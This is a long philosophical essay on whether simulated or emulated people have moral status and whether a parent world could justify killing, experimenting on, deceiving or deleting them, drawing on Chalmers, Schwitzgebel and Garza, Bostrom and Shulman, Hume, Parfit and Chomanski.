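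Almost all moral theories forbid killing five people to save one, although they differ on whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to save four others. If simulated people have the same moral status as us, we therefore don't need to choose a moral theory to conclude that killing five of them to save one person is wrong.

The conclusion might not follow if simulated people mattered only a little. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers says a being has full moral status if it matters as much as an ordinary human and in the same way, and partial status if it matters for its own sake to any extent. If each simulated person counted for less than a fifth of a human, someone who simply adds up the weights would save the human. Chalmers turns the case around, in effect asking whether we would accept counting for less than a fifth of a person in the parent world.

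### If computers cannot be conscious

Someone certain that no computer could be conscious can reject the argument at the start. She knows that she is conscious, so she concludes that she is not simulated. She thinks it is impossible for simulators to kill five of us, so her reaction to imagining it need not affect how she treats computer programs. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, lists the impossibility of conscious sims among the "sim blockers", things that would prevent simulated people from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones. He argues that we cannot know whether any exist.

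She might still think she could be a biological brain wired into a virtual world. In that case, she would presumably say that the people outside must not kill five people in tanks to save one of their own. But that judgement is about people with brains, and she doesn't have to extend it to simulated minds.

People who are less certain cannot avoid the argument as easily. Since we are conscious, we can be simulated people only if simulated people can be conscious. Anyone who gives a 25 per cent chance that we are simulated people, and not just wired-up brains, must therefore give at least a 25 per cent chance that simulated people can be conscious. If she gives the five people on the track the same chance of being conscious, their expected weight is greater than that of one human, because the chance is above 20 per cent. By that method, she should save them.

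This calculation assumes that our computers could produce consciousness if our simulators' computers can. Someone who accepts integrated information theory might reply that our simulators could have the right kind of hardware even if we do not. The calculation also barely constrains Godfrey-Smith (2023), who does not take the simulation hypothesis seriously and so gives it a very low probability.

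### Which simulated people are like us

Imagining ourselves as simulated people with all our present experiences doesn't help us decide how to treat a simulated figure that has none. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers says that today's video game characters run on very simple algorithms and that most people would think they are not conscious. If they aren't, he says, it is fine to shoot them. This would still hold if our own world were a simulation, and it also applies to Bostrom's shadow-people if they have no experiences.

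A simulated person can be like us without being an exact copy of anyone. As Chalmers told Godfrey-Smith, it is enough to simulate "a way that a human being might have been". The simulation doesn't need infinite precision either, because brains are noisy and can't depend on it themselves. The argument would still apply to the historian's simulated German chancellor if he had a worse temper than the real one and different childhood memories.

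The argument's scope also depends on which resemblances to us matter. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers is somewhat attracted to the view that any consciousness gives a being partial moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status. On this view, the argument covers the historian's unfeeling railway planner if he thinks consciously, though someone who follows Singer would say that his lack of feeling is the most important difference between him and us.

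*Critical Analysis of the “No Relevant Difference” Argument* argues, against Schwitzgebel and Garza, that we can often conceive of things that are not possible. Being able to imagine an artificial being just like us doesn't show that one could exist, and finding out would mostly take scientific and empirical knowledge. This is a fair objection to someone who relies only on imagination. It is less effective against someone who thinks we may be simulated, because she already thinks such beings may exist.

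Even so, our simulators might have succeeded where we would fail. Our first simulated people might have only a fraction of a human mental life, and we might not know how large a fraction. We would then have to choose between precaution and risk. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, expects the same choice with AI systems whose personhood is debatable. Imagining ourselves as simulated doesn't help with this choice, because we have no comparable doubt about our own minds.

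### Moral judgement or self-interest

We might object to our simulators killing five of us only because we don't want to die. People often object to decisions that go against them, and they are not always right. A burglar would rather go free, but this does not make his sentence unjust.

Kant used a similar example against the golden rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* gives the most familiar version as "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you." *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a version closer to Chalmers's argument, which the mathematician I. J. Good called the "Meta-Golden Rule" and Vinge paraphrases as treating your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors. If these rules depend only on what we would want, the burglar can use them too. Chalmers needs a judgement about what it would be wrong for simulators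 to do, which may differ from what we would not want them to do.

We can test whether our judgment comes from self-interest by imagining a case in which we benefit. Suppose our simulators offer to kill five strangers in another country to save one simulator, and to give everyone else in the simulation a month of good weather. You are not one of the five, and you would enjoy the weather. If you still think the killing would be wrong, fear for your own life does not explain why.

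Self-interest could also explain why saving the ordinary human seemed right at first. When we assume that we are unsimulated, the human on the track is one of us and the five simulated people are not. If we distrust our judgement when we imagine being the victims, we should distrust it here too.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they could not favour their own side because they did not know their place in that society. We can describe a fairly concrete version of this for simulated people. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, imagine that someone copies your brain state into a computer simulation while you sleep. They assume that a faithful simulation would be conscious, and point out that it could not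 tell that it wasn't the original. If there were a hundred such simulations, you should wake up thinking the odds were 100 to 1 that you were one of them.

Now suppose there are only five. The original and the five simulated people live separate lives, and none of them learns which one is the original. They have to agree on a rule in case a trolley threatens them. If the rule saves the original by killing the simulated people, each of the six has a five in six chance of being killed, compared with one in six if it saves the simulated people. Someone who cared only about her own survival would choose to save the five.

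Rawls thought people behind the veil should choose the principles that make the worst position as good as possible, rather than calculate odds like this. But under either rule here, the worst position is being dead, so his method does not favour saving the original.

The veil cannot show that simulated people are conscious. Nobody could experience being a philosophical zombie, so if the simulated people were zombies, anyone behind the veil could be sure that she was the original. So the calculation helps only people who already accept that simulated people would have experiences. It gives them a reason to save the five even if they distrust their sympathy for the victims.

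### Top-level worlds and longer lives

Someone might accept that simulated people are conscious but say they matter less than unsimulated people. Chalmers considers the view that unsimulated humans have a higher status simply because they live in the "top-level universe", his name for the basement level. He also considers the view that people in brief simulations count for less because they do not last as long. He finds both views "somewhat implausible". In *Reality+* he asks why killing us should be more acceptable just because we are not in the top-level universe.

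Someone who believes that level matters can insist that it does without giving a further reason. Chalmers's question makes that answer look bad, but mostly by appealing to the same intuition that we would still matter if we were simulated. Schwitzgebel and Garza go beyond this intuition, arguing that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status, and that a being's body or underlying architecture matters only if it affects these. They point out that the well-known modern secular theories all base moral status on properties like rational thought, pleasure, pain and relationships. Two people could be alike in all these respects even if one lived at the basement level and the other in a simulation.

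Their account does allow social relationships to count, so a simulator could claim that simulated people have a lower standing because she has power over them or created them. She would have to defend that claim separately, since it concerns her relationship to them and not which level they live on.

Giving only unsimulated people a higher moral status also has odd results when there are more than two levels. If our simulators are themselves simulated, they have no higher status than we do. They can't use their level to justify killing five of us unless they know they are unsimulated, and no experiment can show them that.

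A defender could say instead that people count for less with each level down. If each level halves a person's weight, five of us count for 2.5 of our simulators, so killing five of us to save one of them is still wrong. If each level reduces it to a tenth, five of us count for only half a simulator, and the killing may be acceptable. But a person three levels below the basement would count for a thousandth of a basement person, even if she thought, felt and loved in exactly the same way. The view is consistent, but it is hard to see why anyone would believe it except to favour their own world.

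The length of a life is harder to dismiss, because it affects how much a person loses by dying. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an eighty-year-old woman with ten years left to live and an artificial twin who is otherwise like her but has a thousand. They think the twin's destruction would arguably be the greater tragedy, though the twin does not necessarily have a higher moral status. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses "super-beneficiary" for a being that has more to gain than a human does, whether or not its status is higher.

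Suppose the five simulated people on the track have ten minutes left to live and the human has forty years. Killing the five would take away fifty minutes of life in total. Some people would think this reason enough to save the human, but they should think the same if the five were humans with ten minutes left. If the simulated people could expect to live for a thousand years, the same reasoning would favour saving them instead.

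Another argument against basing moral status on duration does not rely on a single intuition. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers defends his view of Vulcans by comparing them with humans who have only very faint feelings. If beings without feelings hardly matter, then either a tiny difference in feeling makes a huge moral difference, or people with a narrow emotional range matter much less than everyone else. A similar problem arises for duration. If people matter in proportion to how long they live, someone who dies at twenty had only a quarter of the status of someone who dies at eighty, which few people would accept. But if status drops only below some minimum length, anyone defending the view has to explain why a few extra minutes should make such a difference.

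It is also unclear whether to measure the length of a simulated life in the simulator's time or in the simulated person's. A fast enough computer could run eighty years of a person's life in one second of the simulator's time. That person would still live through all eighty years, which is a reason to use his time rather than the simulator's.

### What we can consistently believe

Even people who disagree about the trolley face a limit on what they can believe together. They can't accept all three of these claims:

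- We may be simulated.
- We matter fully, whatever we turn out to be.
- Being simulated is enough to make a being not matter.

If being simulated is enough to make a being not matter, and we turn out to be simulated, then we don't matter. So someone who believes that simulated beings don't matter and that we might be simulated can't consistently believe that we matter whatever we turn out to be. She can still believe that we probably matter, but her confidence has to fit her other beliefs. If she gives a 25 per cent chance that we are simulated and is certain that simulated people don't matter, she can be at most 75 per cent confident that her own children matter.

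| Position | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| No computer could be conscious | That we may be simulated |
| Nothing would matter if we were simulated | That we matter fully, whatever we turn out to be |
| Only people at the basement level matter fully | That we matter fully, whatever we turn out to be |
| Conscious simulated people matter as much as unsimulated people | That being simulated is enough to make a being not matter |

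A listener called Harold put the second of these positions to Chalmers on Philosophy Talk's *Are We Living in a Simulation?* (2023). Harold wrote that if we were in a simulation, it would be a fact that nothing mattered. Chalmers replied that his family, his friends and his work would still matter, as long as we are conscious beings who can find meaning in the world. Harold's view is consistent, but if he holds it, he can be sure that his own family matters only if he is sure that they are not simulated.

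Suppose the historian studying 1914 believes that the people in her simulations are conscious. By Greene's reasoning, running so many ancestor simulations gives her strong evidence that she lives in one herself. If she says that her subjects don't matter because they are simulated, then to be consistent she has to accept that she may not matter either.

This does not tell us how she will treat them. She may never notice the inconsistency, or she may notice it and not care. She may decide that her subjects matter as much as she does but that her research is important enough to justify their deaths.

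She also can't count on a reward for treating them well. Her subjects can't repay her, and her own simulators, if she has any, have promised her nothing. Vinge calls Good's rule a "wonderful, paradoxical idea" but says its payoff is hard to explain and most of his friends don't believe in it. Schwitzgebel (2024) thinks we have little reason to expect kindness from the powerful beings who would control our world. One of the sim blockers Chalmers lists is that simulators might avoid creating conscious sims, but in the *Précis* he says we cannot know whether they will.

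## Whether a parent world could justify using simulated people

Someone may accept that simulated people have moral status, and that their suffering matters, but still think she is entitled to use them. The historian studying 1914 could point out that her subjects cannot stop her, that she made them, and that they would never have lived without her project. A medical researcher could add that her simulations save lives in her own world.

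### Subjects who cannot resist

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a species of rational creatures living among us but too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us regret provoking them. He thought that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would not owe them justice and they could have no rights or property that we had to respect.

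Hume used "justice" to mean mainly the rules of property and promising. He thought people accept these rules because everyone gains when others keep them. If one side can take what it wants, it has no use for such rules. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, lists rough equality of power as one of Hume's circumstances of justice, the conditions under which questions of justice arise.

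Simulated people fit Hume's description better than any living creature. A cow can kick and slaves have revolted, but a simulator could stop a revolt before it began. Wen (2025) points out in *Simulation & Manipulation* that a simulator could in principle alter a simulated person's body, and the starting point of his deliberations, by revising a few lines of code.

Suppose the historian promises a simulated village that its world will keep running, and later wants the computer for something else. If she owed the villagers justice, they could hold her to her promise. If she owes them only humanity, she should avoid hurting or frightening them, but it is less clear that she has to keep her word. Hume's view therefore protects simulated people from cruelty but lets the simulator decide how much they may keep.

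This is a problem for theories that base morality on an agreement for mutual advantage, because nobody needs an agreement with people who cannot refuse. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a follower of Hobbes who thinks visiting aliens would do nothing wrong by killing us for their own benefit, unless we had first made some kind of contract with them. They find this view odious. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom think theories that weigh people's interests by their bargaining power come "perilously close to 'might makes right'" and give no guidance to anyone who wants to help people too weak to bargain.

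If a simulated programmer found a bug that let him corrupt the historian's files, he could threaten her, so under a bargaining theory she would have to take his interests into account. Once she fixed the bug the next morning, she would no longer have to. But he would have the same hopes and feel pain in the same way on both days, so it is hard to believe that he would gain moral claims by finding the bug and lose them when she fixed it.

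Rawls's veil of ignorance would protect simulated people if nobody behind it knew which world they belonged to. But Rawls adopted Hume's idea that justice applies among people of roughly equal power, so he would have to drop that condition before including simulated people. And anyone who puts them behind the veil has already decided that their interests count, so an agreement made there can't be the reason that simulators owe them anything.

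Hume remarked that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America had tempted them to imagine, wrongly, that they were in this position, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. If a simulator's power tempts her in the same way, we have reason to distrust her judgement about what she owes her subjects.

### Makers as owners

People often think that whoever makes a thing owns it. In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that human beings are God's property because God made them. He denied that parents own their children, since parents do not design a child's body and hardly know how it works. A simulator who designed her subjects' minds would meet Locke's standard better than any parent. A historian who copied the layout of the human brain and let the program run would be much more like a parent, because she would have designed very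 little.

Ownership can settle which of two historians may use a simulation, or whether a thief must return it, but not what the owner may do to the people inside. Slaveholders wronged the people they held even when their ownership was legal. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that giving a humanlike mind a lower moral status because it is legally property is about as odious as it was in human slavery.

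They also argue that makers owe their creations more than they owe strangers. Someone who creates a humanlike mind takes on responsibility for its welfare, much as parents do for a child. They think the relation between employer and employee is usually too weak a model, because an employee can support himself and has agreed to the job. They prefer to compare a person who runs a simulated world to a god, and they conclude that she probably has a god's obligation to ensure her creatures do not suffer needlessly.

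Creating simulated people increases what a simulator owes them, even if creating them was a favour, because she has chosen to put them in a position where only she can help. Similarly, a captain who takes passengers out to sea has to bring them home, even if the trip was free and they enjoyed it. A fisherman on another boat may have to help them in an emergency, but he doesn't have to plan his work around their needs. A simulator's subjects are further from other help than any passenger.

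These duties begin before the simulation does. Makers may be able to set how happy their subjects usually are, or how likely they are to find friends and worthwhile work. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would be wrong to make these choices carelessly. They also think the duties pass to anyone who takes over a mind from its first owner. If the historian retired and left her archive of running worlds to a colleague, the colleague could not excuse herself by saying that she had not started them. Citizens of the parent world would also share responsibility if they knowingly accepted laws that let researchers mistreat simulated people.

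The comparison with parents is harder to apply as the simulated population grows. Nobody can give two billion people a parent's attention, and few parents would think it right to let a child grow up not knowing who was raising them. The duty to prevent needless suffering is more realistic, but a researcher can reply that the suffering in her study is needed. To answer her, we have to know whether she may make her subjects suffer for the sake of her results.

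### People who would not otherwise have existed

The historian might say that her subjects have no complaint, because without her project they would never have lived. This defence relies on what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit observed that who gets born depends on exactly when people meet and conceive, so hardly anyone alive today would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars.

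Suppose the historian can start her simulation with a deadly influenza virus in circulation or without it. In the run with influenza, a woman is born in 1930 to parents who met at a funeral. In the other run nobody held that funeral, so her parents never met. The historian can then argue as follows:

1. An act harms a person only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. If the historian had left out the influenza, this woman would never have existed.
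3. The woman's life is hard but worth living, so it is no worse for her than never existing.
4. Including the influenza therefore did not harm her.
5. An act that harms no one wrongs no one.

The argument does not cover people in the run who were already alive when the influenza began, since they would have existed anyway. It also fails for anyone whose life is not worth living, such as a child who knows little except pain. Many philosophers who see no duty to create happy people still think we have strong reasons not to create miserable ones.

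In the case of the woman born in 1930, the weak point of the argument is its last step. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a couple who had not planned to have a child but agreed to produce one as a slave for a slaveholder who offered them $50,000. The child's life is worth living, and the child would not have existed without the deal. Nearly everyone still thinks the couple did something wrong. One explanation is that they wronged the child without making the child worse off, because a person has a right not to be a slave. Another is that it is worse to create someone with a bad life when you could have created someone else with a better one, even if no particular person is made worse off.

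A simulator could reject both explanations and insist that morality is only about making existing people better off. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict view of this kind would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and might give us a moral reason not to if doing so were expensive for people alive now. Most people will not accept this, so they can't accept the simulator's excuse either.

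Even if the historian does no wrong by creating the woman, she may do wrong by what she does later. Suppose that in 1960 the historian starts an epidemic that was not part of the original run, and it kills the woman at thirty, when she would otherwise have lived to eighty. The historian is now choosing between thirty years of life for the woman and eighty, whereas her choice at the start of the simulation was between thirty years and none. By the historian's own test in step 1, the epidemic makes the woman worse off, because she already exists and loses fifty years of life.

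The historian may reply that she would never have created the woman without meaning to start the epidemic, so the woman could not have had her life without her early death. Some people defend eating meat this way. They argue that a steer that has had a good life on the hills would never have lived if the rancher had not planned to slaughter it. In Schwitzgebel and Garza's example, the owner of a humanlike robot decides to scrap it because he would rather spend the $10 a month it costs him on a magazine subscription. He tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had.

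Schwitzgebel and Garza answer with a couple called Ana and Vijay, who have a child and raise him happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide to buy a boat with the money they would have spent on him. Nobody else can easily take him, so they kill him painlessly. They explain that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that the child owes his parents his existence, but say this does not entitle them to end it.

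Ana and Vijay did not have to accept the package, since they could have kept their son and gone without the boat. Likewise, the historian still has a choice despite her earlier intention, because she could cancel the epidemic. The defence is stronger for a simulator who builds the epidemic into the starting conditions and cannot stop it later, since she makes her only choice before any simulated person exists. But Kavka's couple also chose before their child existed, and that did not excuse them.

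Bostrom and Shulman set a higher standard than a life barely worth living. If a digital mind can evaluate its own creation, they think its makers should design and treat it so that it is likely to approve of having been created. The woman born in 1930 might be glad to be alive and still be angry about the influenza. Bostrom and Shulman add that a mind's approval is not enough if its life will probably be wretched, because its makers could have built in that approval. They think we should try to avoid creating such minds.

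### A thousand lives for ten thousand

A medical researcher has a better excuse than a historian, because people's lives depend on her results. Suppose a new virus is spreading in the parent world. Researchers simulate a town of 100,000 people, release the virus there and test a vaccine on half of them. The residents think the outbreak is natural. A thousand of them die, and the vaccine saves 10,000 people in the parent world.

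Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, will be inclined to approve if simulated and unsimulated lives count equally, because 9,000 more people survive than otherwise would, though this depends on the details of the case.

| Case | Simulated people who die | Further lives saved, on average | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial goes as described | 1,000 | 10,000 | +9,000 |
| There is only a 5 per cent chance that the result holds in the parent world | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
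| A slower trial with volunteers would have saved 9,500 people and killed none | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| The researchers delete the whole town afterwards | 100,000 | 10,000 | −90,000 |

The last row assumes that deleting a person counts as killing her. The second row matters most when simulators run many trials and most of them fail. If fewer than one trial in ten produces a vaccine this good, the programme as a whole kills more people than it saves. The third row shows that researchers with a harmless alternative can claim credit only for what the simulation adds to it. Even a strict consequentialist would therefore reject many experiments whose total number of lives saved sounds impressive.

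Philosophers who believe in individual rights may object to the trial even if it saves a net 9,000 lives, because it uses the residents to help others. The researchers can learn whether the vaccine works only if residents are exposed and some of them fall ill. Someone who turns a runaway trolley away from ten people and towards one doesn't use that person in this way, since the ten would be just as safe if the other track were empty.

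The researchers could say that they never wanted anyone to die. That may be true, but they still chose to expose people to a deadly virus without asking them. Some defenders of rights would allow even this to prevent a large enough disaster, such as the death of a billion people, but saving ten people for each one killed is unlikely to reach their threshold. If a government secretly infected a thousand of its own citizens to save 10,000 others, we would call it a crime whether or not the vaccine worked.

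Bostrom and Shulman suggest that some limited harms to digital minds with the moral status of humans or animals might be justified if it would be permissible to treat humans or animals similarly in analogous circumstances. Under this rule, the researchers may infect the simulated town only if it would be permissible to infect a town of their own in similar circumstances. Bostrom and Shulman add that such harms may be harder to justify for digital minds, because it may be easier to create ones that can do the important work without suffering.

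Consequentialists can explain why governments should not secretly infect their own citizens. People would find out, stop trusting doctors and refuse vaccines, and in the end more of them would die. But this explanation doesn't apply to the simulated town, because its residents will never find out and nobody in the parent world has any reason to fear being next. A consequentialist who relies on it therefore has to accept that experiments that would be wrong on anyone else are permissible on simulated people, even though their lives count for just as much. Many people will therefore think that the explanation was wrong, and that secret experiments are wrong mainly because of what they do to the people in them.

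The researchers might instead appeal to loyalty. Most of us think we may do more for our families and fellow citizens than for strangers, and Shulman and Bostrom note that states are far more generous to their own poor than to poorer people abroad. They also warn that people have used similar reasoning to defend the oppression of many human groups. But loyalty mostly concerns whom we help. A country may spend its health budget on its own hospitals, but it may not infect foreigners to protect its citizens. The parent world could therefore give its own patients the first doses of a vaccine, but loyalty would not justify killing simulated people to make it.

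A simulator would be hard to excuse even if she started no outbreaks and only watched those that arose by themselves. Between 1932 and 1972, officials of the United States Public Health Service observed about 400 black men with syphilis in Alabama and left them untreated, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. The officials had not infected the men, but they misled them and kept them from treatment, and hardly anyone now defends what they did. A simulator who watches a plague she could stop has even less of an excuse, because she chose the conditions that led to it.

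### Counting for more

So far, the assumption has been that lives in both worlds count equally. People in the parent world might dispute this. Perhaps they live for thousands of years and enjoy things we can't imagine, so each of them would lose far more by dying than any of us would.

The philosopher Robert Nozick invented "utility monsters" as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much welfare as possible. A utility monster gains far more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. If a posthuman's life contained fifty times as much welfare as ours, a simple utilitarian would let posthumans kill a thousand of us to save twenty-one of their own, because those twenty-one lives would contain as much welfare as 1,050 of ours. Nozick thought a theory with such results was unacceptable.

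A parent world's power over a simulation doesn't show that its people have a greater capacity for welfare. A historian who can delete a simulated continent doesn't necessarily enjoy her life more than the people on it. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to have the greatest capacity for welfare, even though other people may control their lives completely. Some digital minds could fit centuries of experience into one year. Engineers could also design them without the imbalance evolution gave us, which makes our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. That imbalance probably evolved because an animal can lose everything in a few moments in a fire but can't gain nearly as much from one meal.

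Digital minds might also need little energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. If a parent world used utilitarian arguments to justify sacrificing simulated people, the same arguments might therefore justify sacrificing its own people for simulated ones. Shulman and Bostrom say that under the simplest version of utilitarianism, humans should hand everything over to beings who benefit more from it, and die out if they are no longer useful.

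They do not recommend this. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. The third policy is almost as good as possible by utilitarian standards. If digital minds make the world rich enough, it is also nearly as good for humans as getting everything. The same reasoning favours protecting simulated people when their simulators have the great capacity for welfare. If a rich civilization could keep its simulated people safe with a ten-thousandth of its resources, it would be hard to justify sacrificing them to save that fraction. This assumes that the amount they need stays small, which might not be true of Greene's simulated people, because they build computers of their own.

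The simulators could also claim a higher moral status than ours, just as people who experiment on mice usually claim a higher status than the mice. Perhaps some beings stand to us as we stand to mice, and may experiment on us.

Philosophers who deny that any being could have higher moral status than humans have to explain why status stops rising. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a view on which rational capacity matters only up to a threshold that humans have already reached, so more intelligent beings get no extra moral weight. This view would protect us, because we and our simulators are above the threshold and mice are below it, but it is suspiciously convenient. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a surprising coincidence if an important threshold in the value of minds lay close to the human level. Someone who rejects such a threshold and approves of experiments on mice will struggle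 to explain why a sufficiently superior simulator should not experiment on us. But the simulator would have to show that she is superior in a morally relevant way, and her computing power alone would not show that.

### Consent from people who do not know

Researchers who want to expose people to danger normally ask them first. The judges who convicted German doctors at Nuremberg set out ten principles for experiments on people, beginning with the subject's voluntary consent. The subject has to understand what the experiment involves and be free to leave it.

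A simulator can't ask her subjects for consent before they exist. If she is simulating 1914 and tells them about the simulation once they are adults, it will no longer match the real 1914, when nobody knew of one. They could hardly leave, either, since they would have no bodies outside the simulation.

Psychologists sometimes mislead their subjects and tell them the truth afterwards. But those subjects agreed to take part in an experiment, even if they were wrong about its purpose, and they could leave. The historian's subjects never agreed to anything. Medical researchers study babies, who can't consent, but they need a parent's permission, and review committees strictly limit the risks unless the treatment may help the child. In a simulation, the scientist who wants the data may also be the only person able to act as the subjects' guardian, so someone else would have to speak for them.

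A simulator could get real consent by recruiting volunteers in the parent world. Suppose a soldier there agrees to enter the simulation as a digital copy of himself, with his memories blocked until the study ends. If the copy is the same person, he has consented to his own ignorance, as a patient consents to an anaesthetic, but if the copy is a new person, the soldier has volunteered someone else. Any children born inside the simulation haven't consented in either case. The method might work for a short study of a few hundred adults, but it won't supply enough people for a historian to simulate a continent.

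She could also create people who are happy to be subjects. Bostrom and Shulman think nobody should make a digital mind work without its informed consent if it can give it, but they do not think consent is always enough. A simulator might ask a thousand different minds to take part in a painful experiment, get 999 refusals, and make a million copies of the one that agreed, so that all her subjects would have consented.

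Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that anyone who designs an AI deserving the same moral consideration as humans should give it self-respect. They especially worry that people will want to build minds that already desire to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. Such a mind's agreement is sincere, but because the designer built it in, it is little evidence that the sacrifice is good for the mind.

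### Lives at someone else's mercy

A simulator can have complete power over her subjects even if she never hurts them. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks whether it is wrong to create people in that position. He writes about whole brain emulations, computer models that copy a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its mind. Following the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, he says one person is vulnerable to another when she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. She becomes less vulnerable if others can also provide it, if she needs it less, or if rules limit his freedom to withhold it.

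By this standard an emulated person is about as vulnerable as a small child, and she may stay that way throughout her adult life. Chomanski thinks this is bad for an adult. Other adults make themselves vulnerable to people when they fall in love or board a plane, but they choose to do so, whereas nobody asked the emulated person whether she would accept being so vulnerable. They also seldom depend on a friend for survival.

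Chomanski doesn't conclude that creating her is always wrong. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with good prospects. The child will carry a lifelong implant that only Balthasar controls, and he can use it to change the child's moods, intelligence and personality, or to kill the child instantly. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but that accepting would clearly be wrong in a world of selfish people who enjoy cruelty. In a world like ours, he thinks the answer depends on what stops people like Balthasar from abusing their power.

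Some readers will think Balthasar should refuse even in the just world. In the republican tradition, which Chomanski draws on elsewhere, a person is unfree whenever somebody else has arbitrary power over her, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Chomanski could answer that the embryo's only alternative was no life. That answer faces the non-identity problem, but it has some force here because nobody later mistreats the child.

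For our world, he considers inspections, punishments for abuse, and licences for people who want to create emulations. He is doubtful about all of these because the officials enforcing them would be as selfish and ignorant as anyone else. He cites several studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and notes that it is hard to find solid evidence that research review boards protect the people in experiments. Voters might hold the officials to account, but he doubts they would take the trouble to find out how simulated people were doing.

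He would rather rely on competition. If emulated people could earn money, they could pay agencies to protect them and switch agencies if service was poor. Or they could choose their country, and countries would compete for their taxes. The agencies would also have a reason to search for secret laboratories, perhaps by looking for unusual energy use, because every neglected emulation would be a possible customer.

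Chomanski's plan could help emulated people who work in the parent world's economy, but not the people in an ancestor simulation, who don't know that they need protection and whose money is worthless outside. He admits that the plan would probably fail for emulated animals, which can't make contracts or easily communicate their choices. People in an ancestor simulation can do both, but only with one another, so the plan would protect them no better than it would protect the animals. Somebody in the parent world would have to protect them without being paid by them, which means relying again on the officials and review boards that Chomanski distrusts.

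### Rules for research on emulated brains

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain. Researchers would decide how to treat a virtual mouse by comparison with a real one. This gives them guidance before anyone knows whether the virtual mouse is conscious, but the rules for it will be no better than the rules for real mice. Chomanski points out that the main American animal welfare law does not cover the mice and rats that laboratories use most.

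Sandberg suggests strict privacy protection for emulated humans, and either legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, because the hardware is in a sense their body. He thinks encryption or tamper-resistant computers might also help. Gizmodo's description of his concerns also raises the question of whether emulated humans have a right to run in real time, so that they can interact normally with people outside.

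These rules would greatly change the historian's work. If her subjects owned the computer, a trustee would have to hold it for them, since they don't know it exists, and she could not reuse it after her study. Privacy would also be a problem, because she wants to read the ministers' letters and perhaps their thoughts. She might keep everything in the simulation encrypted except a few results, such as whether war had broken out by the end of August, which would be enough to compare thousands of runs. But then neither she nor anyone else could see a famine in time to help.

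Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a press release on Sandberg's paper, lists two of his questions together: how we would know that emulations are accurate enough to be useful to science, and whether they can suffer. A crude model of a brain may be harmless, but it is a poor guide to how people respond to pain. Making the model more accurate gives researchers more reason both to trust its results and to think that it is in pain.

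### When simulated testing would be better

Even so, a simulated experiment might sometimes be more ethical than an ordinary one. It might reduce the danger to people outside the experiment, spare the subjects suffering, or let subjects consent where they otherwise could not (Saad 2023, *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*).

Some research on viruses, for example, involves making them more dangerous to see how they might evolve. An accident in a real laboratory could start a pandemic, but a simulated virus can't infect anyone in the parent world. Saad also suggests replacing animals in painful experiments with simulated counterparts that are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences. Some research of this kind needs no simulated mind. He cites a study in which computer models based on human biology were better than animal experiments at predicting whether drugs would damage the heart.

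Challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately expose people to a disease, have helped to produce vaccines or treatments for smallpox, influenza and malaria. Saad thinks simulated subjects without consciousness could make such trials faster and easier to defend. But researchers who gave the same diseases to conscious simulated people without asking them would be behaving worse than doctors who run modern challenge trials, because volunteers in those trials know what they have agreed to.

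He also argues that the benefits of such testing could be very large. Suppose it led to a psychological treatment that reduced all future suffering by 1 per cent. If a trillion people live in the future, the treatment would prevent as much suffering as ten billion of them would otherwise experience in their whole lives. But a treatment for suffering is hard to test on subjects who feel nothing or feel only pleasure. Unless the researchers could work out its effects without reproducing the suffering, they would need subjects who were really unhappy, and would need those subjects' consent.

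Saad's suggestions therefore work best when the subjects' experiences don't affect the result. A researcher studying heart drugs can leave out the mind, and one studying how a virus spreads can perhaps replace a town's residents with simple figures that move around and cough.

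## Whether stopping, pausing or copying a simulated life harms it

Deleting the simulated town after the vaccine trial killed 100,000 people only if deleting a person counts as killing her. Simulators might dispute that it does. They can stop a program without anyone inside noticing, restart it from the same point a century later, or run it on a thousand computers at once, and nothing quite like this happens to people with biological bodies.

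The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a simulator with these powers in "Non Serviam" (1971). The story is a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb, who creates "personoids", people who live entirely inside a computer. The blog post *Personetics* (2005) quotes Dobb as saying that he can speed up or slow down their time, and liquidate, divide or multiply them. Dobb admits that the electricity bills have to be paid and that his university will one day tell him to finish the experiment. He will then have to switch off the machine, which will end the personoids' world. He means to put this off for as long as he can, but takes no pride in doing so.

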